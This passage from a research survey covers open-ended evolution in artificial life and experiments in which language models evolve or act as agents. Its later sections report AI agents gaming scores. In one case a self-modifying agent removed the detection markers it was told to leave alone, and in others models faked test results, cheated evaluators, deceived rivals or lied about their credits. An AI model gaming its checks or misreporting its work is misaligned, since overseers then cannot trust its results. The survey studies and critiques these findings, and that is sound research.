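The cases in the collection are well supported as examples, because the researchers involved described them first-hand and in many cases found the loophole, closed it and saw the behaviour disappear. But Lehman and colleagues chose the anecdotes because they were surprising, and did not count the experiments in which nothing surprising happened. They believe badly specified scores are probably the most common source of surprise in the field. This is an informed impression, but we can't tell from it how often such scores cause trouble. They suggest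 a survey to find out how often researchers are surprised.

It is hard to say whether the collection makes exploits look more or less common than they are. People who answer a call for good stories are unlikely to submit uneventful experiments. But published papers usually describe only the final, corrected experiment, and researchers may miss an exploit whose results look plausible. The exploits in the collection were often conspicuous; one optical design, for example, had a lens more than 20 metres thick.

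*SpecBench* (2026) includes a study of how often AI agents game a score when they repeatedly revise code to raise it. The agents raised the score without improving performance on the real task in 73.8 per cent of optimisations on KernelBench, where the task is to write faster code for graphics processors, and 46.8 per cent on ALE-Bench, a set of problems from programming contests. The share rose from 26.4 to 57.8 per cent as the number of optimisation steps increased from 10 to 100. These figures cannot be applied to Avida or GenProg, where the programs and scores are very different, but the increase is consistent with the idea that a longer search has more chances to find a loophole.

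### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies selection to AI agents that rewrite their own code. Its name comes from a theoretical program, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming problems instead.

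Each agent consists of a language model, which stays the same throughout the run, and code that gives the model tools and a way of working. The run starts with a single agent in an archive and repeats four steps:

1. The system chooses a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be chosen, as are those with fewer working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. A language model examines the parent's test logs and proposes a new feature.
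3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

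Keeping weaker agents helped the system improve. The line leading to the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in performance, much as some lines leading to EQU included harmful mutations. The system made less progress when Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working agent, and also when the original agent made all the modifications.

Most of the improvement was probably real, because it carried over to tests that had played no part in selection. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot's problems, about twice as many as the first agent. When the researchers replaced the language model in both agents with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench problems and the first agent solved 19.0 per cent.

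### An agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues found a clear case of gaming when they used the system to fix a fault in the agents. The fault was that the language model sometimes wrote out a command and a made-up result instead of running the command. In one example, it reported that software tests had passed when it had never run them. The developers' own summary, Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, counts such fake logs as gaming the reward. That seems doubtful for the main experiment, since an agent's score depended on the benchmark's tests, not its own report.

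To reduce the fault, the researchers wrote a new score, out of 2, that rewarded agents for using tools without making up results. The agents' code recorded special markers whenever a tool really ran. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring software counted this as an imitated tool call.

Over 150 rounds, one agent legitimately scored 1.67 out of 2.0. Its line had evolved better ways to detect made-up tool calls, and tried remedies such as deleting them from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. It had stopped recording the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the scoring software had nothing to detect. The system was more likely to choose parents with higher scores, so it favoured this agent over the one that had made real progress. The researchers discovered the cheating because the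 archive preserved every change to the code.

Selection explains why the system would favour such an agent, but not why the language model proposed the change. Mutations in Avida are random, whereas a language model can read instructions and code. The altered code recorded the same tool calls in a different format, so the model may have removed the markers while reorganising the records, not to raise the score. The scoring code was also hidden from the agent. But Zhang and colleagues report that gaming was more frequent when agents could see that code, which suggests at least some gaming depended on knowing how the score worked.

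Other systems that evolve code with language models have had similar problems. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that some of the fast graphics-processor programs from Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs that search for mathematical constructions. Some programs exploited gaps in the software that checked their answers.

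### Selecting on hidden scores

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, changes how selection works by judging an agent on its descendants' performance as well as its own score. Gaming remains a concern. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to audit published runs of five systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. The model flagged suspect changes in all five, though such auditors make mistakes.

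AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent, selects rewrites using a score the agent does not see. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, let each agent improve its solutions using a public score, then graded the final solutions on private data. The system kept a rewrite only if it raised the private grade. In an eight-day run, it kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites.

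Srikanth and colleagues then checked for gaming on a type of task that had not been used in selection. Agents wrote code for graphics processors and could see how fast it ran in isolation. The researchers put the code into complete training programs to see whether the speed gain was real. The rate of gaming fell from 55 per cent (about 21 of 38 cases) for the first agent to 32 per cent (about 12 cases) for the last. An agent designed by people had a rate of 39 per cent.

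This is encouraging, but it comes from one run and a few cases, and Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which rewrites were responsible. The last agent's prompts included a reminder that private data would determine its score and that it should prefer robust solutions, which may have helped.

Hiding a score stops an agent from aiming at it directly, but selection still depends on it. Ofria's organisms had no access to their test results, yet they evolved to pass the tests. Selection on the private grade in AIDE² could therefore favour agents that exploit a flaw in the grading, even if no agent has identified the flaw.

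Srikanth and colleagues also note that AIDE² repaired a broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. One scoring script failed on every test case if a single case failed, and the last agent included a patch that prevented this. But the flaw could only lower an agent's score, so selection for a higher score would favour the repair.

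## Why do artificial life systems stop producing new forms?

Selection can find unexpected loopholes, but in most artificial worlds the surprises become rarer over time. Standish observed that Tierra and Avida produced a rich variety of organisms at first, but new ones gradually stopped appearing. Life on Earth, by contrast, has kept producing new forms for about four billion years. Researchers call this open-ended evolution, and many have tried to build a system that does the same.

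### What counts as open-ended?

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of open-ended evolution. According to López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, some require only that a system keep producing novelty, while others also require its complexity to grow without a preset limit. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) states the stricter view formally. Given a complexity measure C, for every time t there must be a time t′ at which C(t′) is greater than C(t).

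Novelty alone is easy to produce. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) describes a very simple system by Arend Hintze that generates new entities indefinitely, although they are all statistically much the same. Packard and colleagues therefore ask for "interesting" new kinds of entities and interactions, and admit that the word is subjective. They also list other things evolution might keep producing, such as improvements in the ability to evolve, and major transitions, in which separate organisms become parts of a larger one.

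Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues proposed three levels of novelty, which *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) summarises with examples. Variation is a change that an existing model of the system allows, such as a flipped bit in a genome. Innovation changes the model, as when a new species joins an ecosystem. Emergence changes the concepts that people need to build such models, as when solitary organisms become colonies.

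A run can keep producing new forms without those forms becoming more complex. Hiroki Sayama's Hash Chemistry is a family of models that score patterns with a hash function, which turns any data into a fixed but random-looking number. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026, *Hash Chemistry*) studied a version in which patterns are groups of connected cells on a grid. The computer repeatedly picks two patterns, and the one with the higher score copies itself, with errors, over the other. On a grid of 200 by 200 cells, patterns still averaged only two or three cells after 20,000 time steps, but the model kept producing patterns that had never appeared before.

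This could continue for a very long time, because with 1,000 types of cell, the number in the paper's smaller experiments, there are 4 million possible patterns of two cells and 20 billion of three. Such a run meets a definition based on novelty but not one based on complexity, at least if size is a fair measure of complexity. In Banzhaf's terms, it produces only variation.

### Measuring adaptation by persistence

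Mark Bedau and Norman Packard started from the idea that a useful innovation should last longer than a useless one. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, used this idea to compare artificial systems with the fossil record. The researcher first decides which components to count, such as genotypes or, for fossils, families of species. Each component has a counter, called its activity, that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. The counters give three statistics:

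- Diversity is the number of components present.
- Mean activity is the total activity of those components divided by their number.
- New activity is the total activity of the components that have just lasted longer than chance would explain, also divided by the number present.

Suppose a population contains three genotypes that have existed for 60, 25 and 5 time steps. Diversity is 3 and mean activity is 30. If chance can explain survival for up to 20 steps, and the researcher counts activity values from 20 to 30 as newly successful, only the 25-step genotype qualifies. New activity is its value of 25 divided by the diversity of 3, or about 8.3.

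To find out what chance can explain, Bedau and colleagues ran a neutral shadow, a copy of the system without natural selection. Whenever an organism reproduced or died in the real run, a randomly chosen organism did the same in the shadow, so a genotype could last there only through luck. The mutation rate was the same in both runs. The researchers set the threshold for new activity near the activity value that was equally common in both runs, and subtracted the shadow's activity from the real run's. They then sorted systems into three classes.

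| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| 2: bounded adaptive activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3: unbounded adaptive activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

The test was applied to Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate. When agents rarely interacted and lost few resources to a regular tax, Echo did no better than its shadow and fell into class 1. With moderate mutation, frequent interaction and a higher tax, it reached class 2. It never reached class 3 because its diversity did not keep growing.

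The fossil record did fall into class 3. Bedau and colleagues analyzed one set of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and another of 3,358 families of marine animals, both covering the time since the Cambrian explosion. Diversity grew, and new families continued to appear and persist.

The comparison with the fossil record was not quite fair to Echo, because nobody can run a neutral shadow of the Earth. Bedau and colleagues instead assumed that any family that left fossils must have been reasonably well adapted. They also acknowledged that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which makes diversity seem to grow faster than it did. Their definition of "unbounded" refers to what happens as time goes to infinity, which no finite record can establish.

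### Geb and a stricter control

Alastair Channon's Geb was the first self-contained artificial system to pass the test. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents that Actively Process and Transform their Environment* (Channon, 2006) describes Geb's world as a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each with room for one agent. An agent's genome contains rules for growing a neural network, which takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. The network's outputs make the agent turn, move forward, mate with the agent in front or kill it. Geb has no explicit fitness function, so an agent's success depends entirely on what it and the other agents do.

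In every run, agents of the first dominant species turned in circles while trying to fight and mate. Other agents then evolved to turn towards them and attack. Later behaviours were too complicated for Channon to interpret, which is why the statistics mattered.

Geb passed in a different way from the fossil record. It could hold at most 400 agents, and each network had at most 20 neurons, so diversity could not keep growing. But mean activity grew with no sign of levelling off, a possibility Bedau and colleagues had noted but never observed.

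Channon then looked for weaknesses in the test. A single gene that lasts forever can raise the mean indefinitely, so Channon also required the median to keep rising. A more serious problem was that the shadow evolved separately from the real run, so after millions of time steps it contained very different genes and was no longer a good control.

Channon therefore reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 time steps. At the next check, a component gained a point if it was present only in the real run, lost a point if it was present only in the shadow, and kept its score if it was present in both. Under these rules, 15 of 20 runs still showed unbounded activity. Three of the others effectively went extinct, and in the other two the only remaining species stopped reproducing.

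The control can reverse a result. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied the revised method to a simulation in which agents move around a grid and eat one another. They counted inherited trait values, such as a speed of 3, as components. Total activity seemed to grow without limit in 8 of 20 runs before they applied the control and in none afterwards. New activity was almost always zero. A trait value gains a point whenever any agent has it, whether or not it helps the agent, and the control removes most of that effect. De Pinho and Sinapayen judged the curves by eye and note that counting individuals or species might give a different answer.

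### The MODES measures

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019), in *The MODES Toolbox*, argue that open-endedness is a matter of degree and that classifying systems as open-ended or not has been largely unproductive. They also point out that components can gain activity simply because selection preserves them. If more than half the components gain activity this way, even the median activity can rise indefinitely while the rest of the population makes only limited progress. This is a reasonable worry about Geb, although its positive new activity shows that new adaptive components kept appearing.

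Dolson and colleagues' alternative starts by filtering out short-lived mutants. A genotype counts only if it still has descendants a set number of generations later. They also replace each instruction in the genome with one that does nothing, and ignore those whose loss makes no difference to fitness. They then calculate four measures:

- Change is the number of persistent genotypes that were not in the previous sample.
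- Novelty is the number that have never been in any earlier sample.
- Complexity is the largest number of instructions that matter to fitness in any one genotype.
- Ecology is the diversity of the persistent genotypes, using the same kind of index as Ray's.

If a population evolves from genotype A to genotype B and back to A, the return counts as change but not as novelty.

One set of Avida experiments compared runs with no rewarded tasks to runs with the usual nine, using 30 populations at each of three sizes. Without tasks, complexity rose quickly, fell and then levelled off, probably because selection favoured simpler copying code. With nine tasks, complexity was still rising when the runs ended. Novelty gradually declined, and ecology stayed low. This is almost the reverse of what happened on the small Hash Chemistry grids, where new patterns kept appearing but did not get larger.

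López-Díaz and colleagues object that some of the MODES measures make sense only in Avida, which seems too strong, since Dolson and colleagues also used them on simple bit strings. Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham raise a harder objection, which appears in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025). They argue that a truly open-ended system will eventually move beyond any measure researchers define in advance. Activity statistics have this problem because someone must choose the components before the run. Bedau and colleagues replied that major innovations should leave traces at other levels. For example, the origin of multicellular life would show up as a burst of new cell types.

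### Running out of tasks

One explanation for stagnation in Avida is that its list of rewarded tasks is finite. Once organisms can perform all nine, including EQU, they can gain only by working more efficiently. Complexity stopped growing much sooner in the environment without tasks, which supports this explanation.

Hash Chemistry has no fixed list of possible patterns. Its hash function can score a pattern of any size, and the number of possible patterns multiplies with every part added. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one random pattern in 1,000 scores above 0.999. Improvements become rarer as scores rise, but a better pattern nearly always exists.

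In the original model, replicators were groups of particles close together in space. Crowded particles took so much computing time that Sayama had to limit their density, which stopped the groups from growing. In *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System*, Sayama (2024) removed space from the model and represented each replicator as a simple collection of particles. The average and maximum sizes of replicators then grew much more, with no apparent limit.

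But the replicators became less varied. Horiguchi and Sayama attribute this to overly strong selection, since every contest depended only on the two scores. An endless supply of better solutions can therefore sustain one kind of progress without producing anything like the diversity of life. Packard and colleagues add that the hash function, though it never runs out of better solutions, is still a score the experimenter chose in advance.

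### When organisms change the environment

A fixed environment may also bring evolution to a halt, because selection favors few changes in a well-adapted population. But changing the environment from outside has not been enough to prevent this. Dolson and colleagues evolved strings of 20 bits and switched between two fitness functions every 500 generations. Each switch caused a burst of change that soon died away. In another experiment, organisms lost fitness if they resembled others. This produced lasting change and diversity, but no more novelty than usual at the end, presumably because the population kept returning to old genotypes.

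Andrew Stout and Lee Spector tried to get systems nobody would consider lifelike to pass the activity test, including some whose fitness functions changed at regular intervals. Channon reports that none of them passed. Stout and Spector concluded that new adaptations must always be necessary and possible while older ones remain useful, which is hard to arrange with a simple score.

Thomas Ray tried a more varied environment in the 1990s with Network Tierra. Its organisms could move between real computers in search of spare processing time, which varied by machine and by hour. The organisms started with two types of cell. Selection could preserve the difference between them, but it did not add new types.

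In Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley's Chromaria, organisms create opportunities for one another. They are coloured circles, and each must find a place that matches its colours before it can reproduce. It then settles there and becomes part of the surroundings that later organisms have to match.

Soros tested three conditions in Chromaria by removing them in control experiments. The conditions were that organisms had to meet a minimum standard before reproducing, new types had to create new ways of meeting it, and individuals had to control how they interacted with the world. Dolson and colleagues report strong evidence that change and novelty in Chromaria depended on all three. These experiments support the idea that organisms need to keep creating new opportunities, but they do not show that the three conditions are enough for evolution to continue indefinitely.

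In Hash Chemistry, Horiguchi and Sayama made the result of some contests depend on which two patterns met, so that A might beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Populations explored the most patterns when about 40 per cent of contests worked this way. When all contests did, no pattern was consistently better than the others, and patterns stayed small.

### Letting genomes grow

When long genomes are at a disadvantage, selection may remove extra code before it becomes useful. But size-neutral runs of Tierra, which remove this disadvantage, still had long periods of stasis, and Standish found no growth in complexity in one such run.

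Geb also does not directly penalize genome length. When two agents mate, the software cuts their genomes at positions that differ by one bit, so a child's genome can be slightly longer or shorter than its parents'. Useful genes often exist in many copies, so a mutation in one copy does not destroy the function.

Longer genomes alone cannot explain why Geb passed the test. Channon considered a version with the same changes in genome length but random selection. Its real and shadow populations would be statistically equivalent, so the corrected activity would fluctuate around zero. Letting genomes grow with little penalty gives evolution more material, but organisms must also have some use for it.

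### New kinds of individual

Major transitions are among the biggest innovations in the history of life, but most digital worlds offer few ways for them to occur. Even in Heather Goldsby's experiments, groups could reproduce only because the software was written to allow it.

DISHTINY, a system by Matthew Moreno and Charles Ofria, lets cells form groups and groups form larger groups. Packard and colleagues describe the signalling networks and cooperative structures that evolved in it at several scales. They also say Hash Chemistry offers a route to larger individuals, because its hash function can score a group as easily as a single particle. Both systems remove a real restriction, but neither has produced an ongoing series of new kinds of individual comparable to Earth's.

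Open-ended evolution may not need a series of major transitions. Packard and colleagues note that John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who popularised the idea, thought that the transitions on Earth could easily not have happened and that there might be no more. Evolution could therefore keep producing new species and adaptations for a very long time without another transition.

### More space and computing time

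Artificial life systems may stop producing new forms simply because they are too small. A computer with fixed memory can hold only a limited number of components, so diversity must eventually reach a limit. Channon therefore uses David Ackley's more practical standard, indefinite scalability, which requires that whenever a system reaches its limit, more space or memory should allow it to reach a higher one.

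Geb meets this standard over the range that Channon tested, but its complexity grows very slowly. Channon measured complexity as the number of genes involved in developing an agent's neural network. Doubling both the length of the world's sides and the maximum number of neurons added just under two genes to the most complex agents. If that trend continued, the most complex agents in a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents would have about 53 active genes. Humans and the worm *C. elegans* each have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins.

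A larger world had a much more sudden effect in Hash Chemistry. Patterns stayed small in every run on grids of up to 300 by 300 cells. On grids between 320 and 400 cells wide, at least half of the runs produced very large patterns, and the average size at the end rose to about 1,700 to 3,200 cells.

The growth came from the way the model chose competitors. It picked two occupied cells at random and made the patterns that contained them compete. A pattern of s cells in a world with N occupied cells therefore had the following chance of taking part:

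chance of selection = 1 − (1 − s/N)²

With 1,000 occupied cells, a 10-cell pattern had about a 2 per cent chance of competing and a 100-cell pattern had a 19 per cent chance. Large patterns competed more often, which gave them more opportunities to copy themselves and grow.

Horiguchi and Sayama found that this process did not need a large grid. When they joined the opposite edges, so that a pattern leaving one side reappeared on the other, enormous patterns took over in 29 of 30 runs, including runs on grids only 200 cells wide. The original grids had seemed too small largely because their edges cut off growing patterns before they could take over.

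The result was also a poor kind of open-endedness. A single structure came to dominate replication and filled about 65 per cent of the grid, whatever the grid's size. The patterns had become much larger, but size is weak evidence of complex organisation.

In Avida, raising the population from 500 to 2,000 made little difference to the rate of change when there were no tasks, and increased it slightly when there were nine. This range of population sizes is small compared with natural populations, but the result suggests that extra organisms help more when there is something in the environment to discover.

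### Missing mechanisms or insufficient scale?

Some researchers have put considerable effort into scaling up their simulations. Chan (2023), in *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata*, used parallel computing to run large evolving worlds of Lenia, a system of smoothly changing patterns, to try to produce evolution that never stops. Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, reran simulations from a related system at six sizes and seven durations. They found organised structures larger than the original grid. These structures could not have appeared in the smaller world, so small experiments can miss important behaviour. But this result does not show that evolution continues to produce new structures.

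Others think artificial life systems lack something essential. In *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) argue that living systems can change the rules that govern their own behaviour, and that models also need to let systems change how those rules change. Many artificial worlds allow only part of this. In Tierra, for instance, the copying code evolves, but the instruction set and the rules for allocating CPU time do not. The argument is plausible, but Abramsky and colleagues do not test it by comparing systems with and without this ability.

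In some systems, a specific mechanism clearly limits diversity. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* examines Ecolab, a simulated ecosystem in which diversity stays bounded because mutation tends to preserve how densely species are connected to one another. Diversity could keep growing only if evolution made those connections sparser over time, so running the simulation longer under the same rules would not help.

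The evidence so far favours a combination of the two explanations. The original Hash Chemistry lacked computing power, and removing that limit allowed its replicators to grow. But changes in mechanism, such as joining the edges of a grid or letting organisms alter their surroundings, have often made a larger difference than extra computing power. Geb's slow growth suggests that more computing power will not produce the complexity of living organisms unless a system also uses it more effectively.

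Whether any system has succeeded depends on the standard. Horiguchi and Sayama say that one grid-based version of Hash Chemistry combines continuous adaptation, unbounded growth, diversity and interaction in space. Their claim rests on particular measurements over limited runs, and they later found that patterns stay at two or three cells on small grids, which makes "unbounded growth" hard to accept as a general description. As of 2024, Channon knew of only one self-contained artificial system, Geb, that had passed the revised activity test. But Dolson and colleagues wrote that researchers agreed they were not particularly close to building a fully open-ended system.

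These positions are compatible, because the activity test requires adaptive components to keep appearing and accumulating, not a digital equivalent of the biosphere. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) notes that activity statistics do not distinguish innovations that build on earlier ones from those that do not. It is especially hard to check whether Geb's innovations build on earlier ones, because its neural networks are unreadable. Channon has called for a system that passes the same test and evolves behaviours that people can see and understand.

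## What happens when language models take part in the evolution?

A language model can do three jobs in an evolution experiment. It can write the mutations, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It can score how new or interesting a simulated world looks. Or it can control the agents, so that the population consists of many copies of a model in one world.

When language models control the agents, other processes can be mistaken for evolution, because a trained model has habits before the experiment starts and agents that can read can copy one another. Selection explains a behaviour only if agents pass it on to their offspring and it becomes more common because agents that have it leave more offspring. If an agent already behaves that way when it is alone, the behaviour probably came from the model's training or the prompt. If agents adopt it after seeing others do it, and none of them has reproduced,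 it spread by imitation.

### Evolving Core War programs

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, the game that Tierra descends from. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, the idea that species must keep adapting just to keep up, because their competitors adapt too.

The algorithm starts with one program, or warrior, and evolves a second that defeats it. In each later round, it evolves a new warrior in battles against all the earlier winners at once. Within a round, it keeps a grid of warriors, sorted by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and repeats four steps:

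1. It picks a warrior from the grid at random.
2. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, receives the warrior's code and a short manual for the Redcode language, and rewrites the code to try to improve it.
3. The new warrior fights the earlier winners.
4. The new warrior enters the cell of the grid that matches its behaviour, if that cell is empty or its occupant scored lower.

Warriors therefore compete for a place only with others that behave similarly, so weak but unusual designs can survive and lead to strong ones. When the researchers replaced the grid with a single cell, the warriors became significantly worse.

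The score rewards a warrior both for surviving and for destroying its opponents. In a battle between N warriors, the software gives out N points evenly over time, split equally among the warriors still running at each moment. If two warriors both survive to the end, each gets 1 point. If one crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5.

The Core War warriors that the model wrote in a single attempt, without evolution, defeated an average of only 1.7 per cent of 294 human-written warriors. The researchers then evolved one specialist against each of the 294 for a single round. As a group, the specialists defeated or tied with 96.3 per cent of the human warriors, but the average specialist did so against only 27.9 per cent.

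Longer runs produced better generalists. Kumar and colleagues ran the algorithm 96 times from different human warriors and tested the winners against 317 human warriors that had not been used to evolve them. Over the rounds, winners defeated or tied with a larger share of these opponents on average, even when each new warrior had to face only the latest winner. One evolved warrior defeated or tied with 84.54 per cent, about three times the average for the specialists. The researchers chose this warrior as a strong example, so its score overstates the typical gain.

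Over the rounds, the runs grew more alike in behaviour, while their code stayed about as different as before. Kumar and colleagues compared behaviour using each warrior's scores against the human warriors, and code using a text model that turns each program into a list of numbers. Avida's populations had also evolved the same function, EQU, with very different programs. The convergence in behaviour was weak, though, and visible only in averages over many runs. It also doesn't prove that the warriors use the same strategy, since any two that defeat nearly every human warrior will have nearly the same scores.

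Progress was less circular when new warriors faced more of the earlier winners. When each new warrior faced only the latest winner, the runs produced many sets of three warriors in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Facing up to ten earlier winners reduced the number of these sets by 77 per cent.

This process involves real inheritance and selection, because new warriors inherit edited code and battles decide which ones stay in the grid. The model's training made useful edits more likely, but the model did poorly without evolution, which suggests that training did not supply good strategies ready-made. The arms race is one-sided, though, because earlier winners never adapt to the warriors that defeat them.

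### Searching for worlds that look new

Several of the same researchers had earlier used a model as a judge. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes ASAL, a system that searches through the rules and starting states of artificial worlds. It runs a world and passes images of it to CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. ASAL can look for a world that matches a description, such as "a caterpillar", a set of worlds that look as different as possible, or a world that keeps changing in appearance. For the last of these, it compares each image with the most similar earlier image from the same world. The researchers scored all 262,144 rules this way in the family that includes Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours. Conway's rules came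 in the top 5 per cent. The researchers did not try this search in Lenia, because early experiments suggested that novelty was hard to sustain there.

ASAL selects the settings of worlds, not the organisms in them. When it searches for variety, it mutates the settings and keeps the most diverse set, but the patterns inside a world need not reproduce or compete. A high score for lasting novelty therefore means that a world keeps producing images that CLIP represents differently from earlier ones, whereas the activity statistics used on Geb are meant to detect adaptation. A later system, ASAL++, adds a second model that proposes new targets during the search, so the goal changes but still comes from a model outside the world. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes its use in Lenia.

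### Agents with inherited personalities

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a world in which language-model agents eat, reproduce and die. A run starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. Each starts with 50 units of energy and loses one per time step, but can gain more by finding food. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. Agents can also send messages, give energy to neighbours or take it from them, and spend energy to produce an offspring. They all run the same model, whose weights never change.

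An offspring inherits eight numbers that describe its parent's personality, including agreeableness, dominance and reproductive drive, and the software includes them in its prompt. Most traits range from −1 to 1, and each trait has a 50 per cent chance of changing at birth, by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. Agents can also write notes, which the researchers call artifacts. These remain in the world after their creator dies, and other agents can read, edit or destroy them.

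TerraLingua therefore meets the conditions for natural selection, provided that the traits affect how many offspring an agent leaves. But the main analysis tracks behaviour and artifacts, not whether the traits shifted over the generations. A shift would also be hard to interpret without a control, because mutation alone typically moves a trait by about 0.21 in one generation and about 0.67 over ten, a third of the full range. A version of Bedau and colleagues' neutral shadow could show whether selection had any effect beyond this drift.

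The researchers ran each version of the world five times, for up to 3,000 steps. The table shows six of the eight versions.

| Version | Average length of run, in steps | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (scarce food, prompt invites agents to choose their own goals) | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No such invitation | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Agents cannot see existing artifacts | 2,251 | 3.3 |
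| Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| The same, with abundant food | 419 | 3.7 |

Populations told to be creative died out because the agents wrote notes instead of looking for food and reproducing. In Tierra, selection would have removed programs that did not copy themselves. Here, every agent received the instruction at every step, so no offspring could be born without it. Personality traits might have made some agents less responsive to the instruction, but these populations lasted little longer than one lifespan, which left almost no time for selection.

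A second language model, which the researchers call the AI Anthropologist, read the logs after each run and traced which artifacts drew on earlier ones. In one run, early proposals to collaborate led to a protocol for sharing energy and then to a detailed master plan. The longest chain of artifacts averaged 175 links in the standard version and 102 with abundant food. Chains were much shorter when agents could not see existing artifacts. Most artifacts were repetitive, and in the standard version only about 0.4 per cent received a medium or high score for novelty.

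The inherited personalities seem to have contributed little to this accumulation. When the researchers removed the personality traits, the artifacts were just as complex by a combined measure of vocabulary, grammar and predictability. Agents accumulated ideas by reading and rewriting one another's notes, and this kind of cultural inheritance does not require selection among the agents.

Much of the agents' behaviour probably came from the model's training. They shared energy in every version of the world and rarely fought, which the researchers attribute to training that makes language models cooperative. In one of the exceptions, an agent posted a false warning that there was little food in the south, and wrote in its recorded reasoning that it wanted to keep others out of its way.

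### Deaths without births

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns built by the company Emergence AI, each run for 15 days with ten agents. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and they died if it ran out or if the others voted to remove them. An agent could be added only if a proposal won 70 per cent of the vote and was carried out, which never happened. Because agents had no offspring to inherit anything, deaths could change which agents remained but could not start selection over generations.

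Four of the towns each used a single model, with the same roles, rules and starting resources. The fifth mixed all four models, and three of its ten agents survived. The table gives the share of each model's actions that were thefts, assaults or arson.

| Model | Survivors in its own town | Crimes in its own town | Crimes in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
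| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |

Angelo (2026) reported in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* that the Grok agents committed about 180 crimes and died out within four days. The single-model towns differed only in the model, and repeated runs gave broadly similar outcomes, so the models' training probably explains most of the contrast between the towns.

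The prompts also encouraged some of the violence. They told agents that asserting dominance, for example by punching someone, could gain them influence, but added that physical violence was criminal. The agent called the conflict mediator had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict". The towns therefore tested how each model handled contradictory instructions as much as how it behaved when left alone. Agents could still be dishonest in a town without crimes. In the Claude town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which an agent falsely claimed to have no credits when asking for some, more than in any other town.

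Akkil and colleagues also argue that an agent's behaviour depends on the population around it. The best evidence is that Grok's crime rate in the mixed town was about a tenth of its rate in the Grok town. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles, while Grok agents filled all ten roles in the Grok town. The evidence that Claude agents behaved worse in the mixed town is very thin, because it is three crimes by one agent whose role was to take risks. These figures come from one run of each town, and Akkil and colleagues present them as illustrations, not as proof of cause and effect.

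According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the developers said that the models turned to crime because they had time to evolve distinct personalities. The agents accumulated memories and relationships, which can change how they act, but none passed these on to offspring, so they did not evolve in the biological sense.

### Cheating that spreads by example

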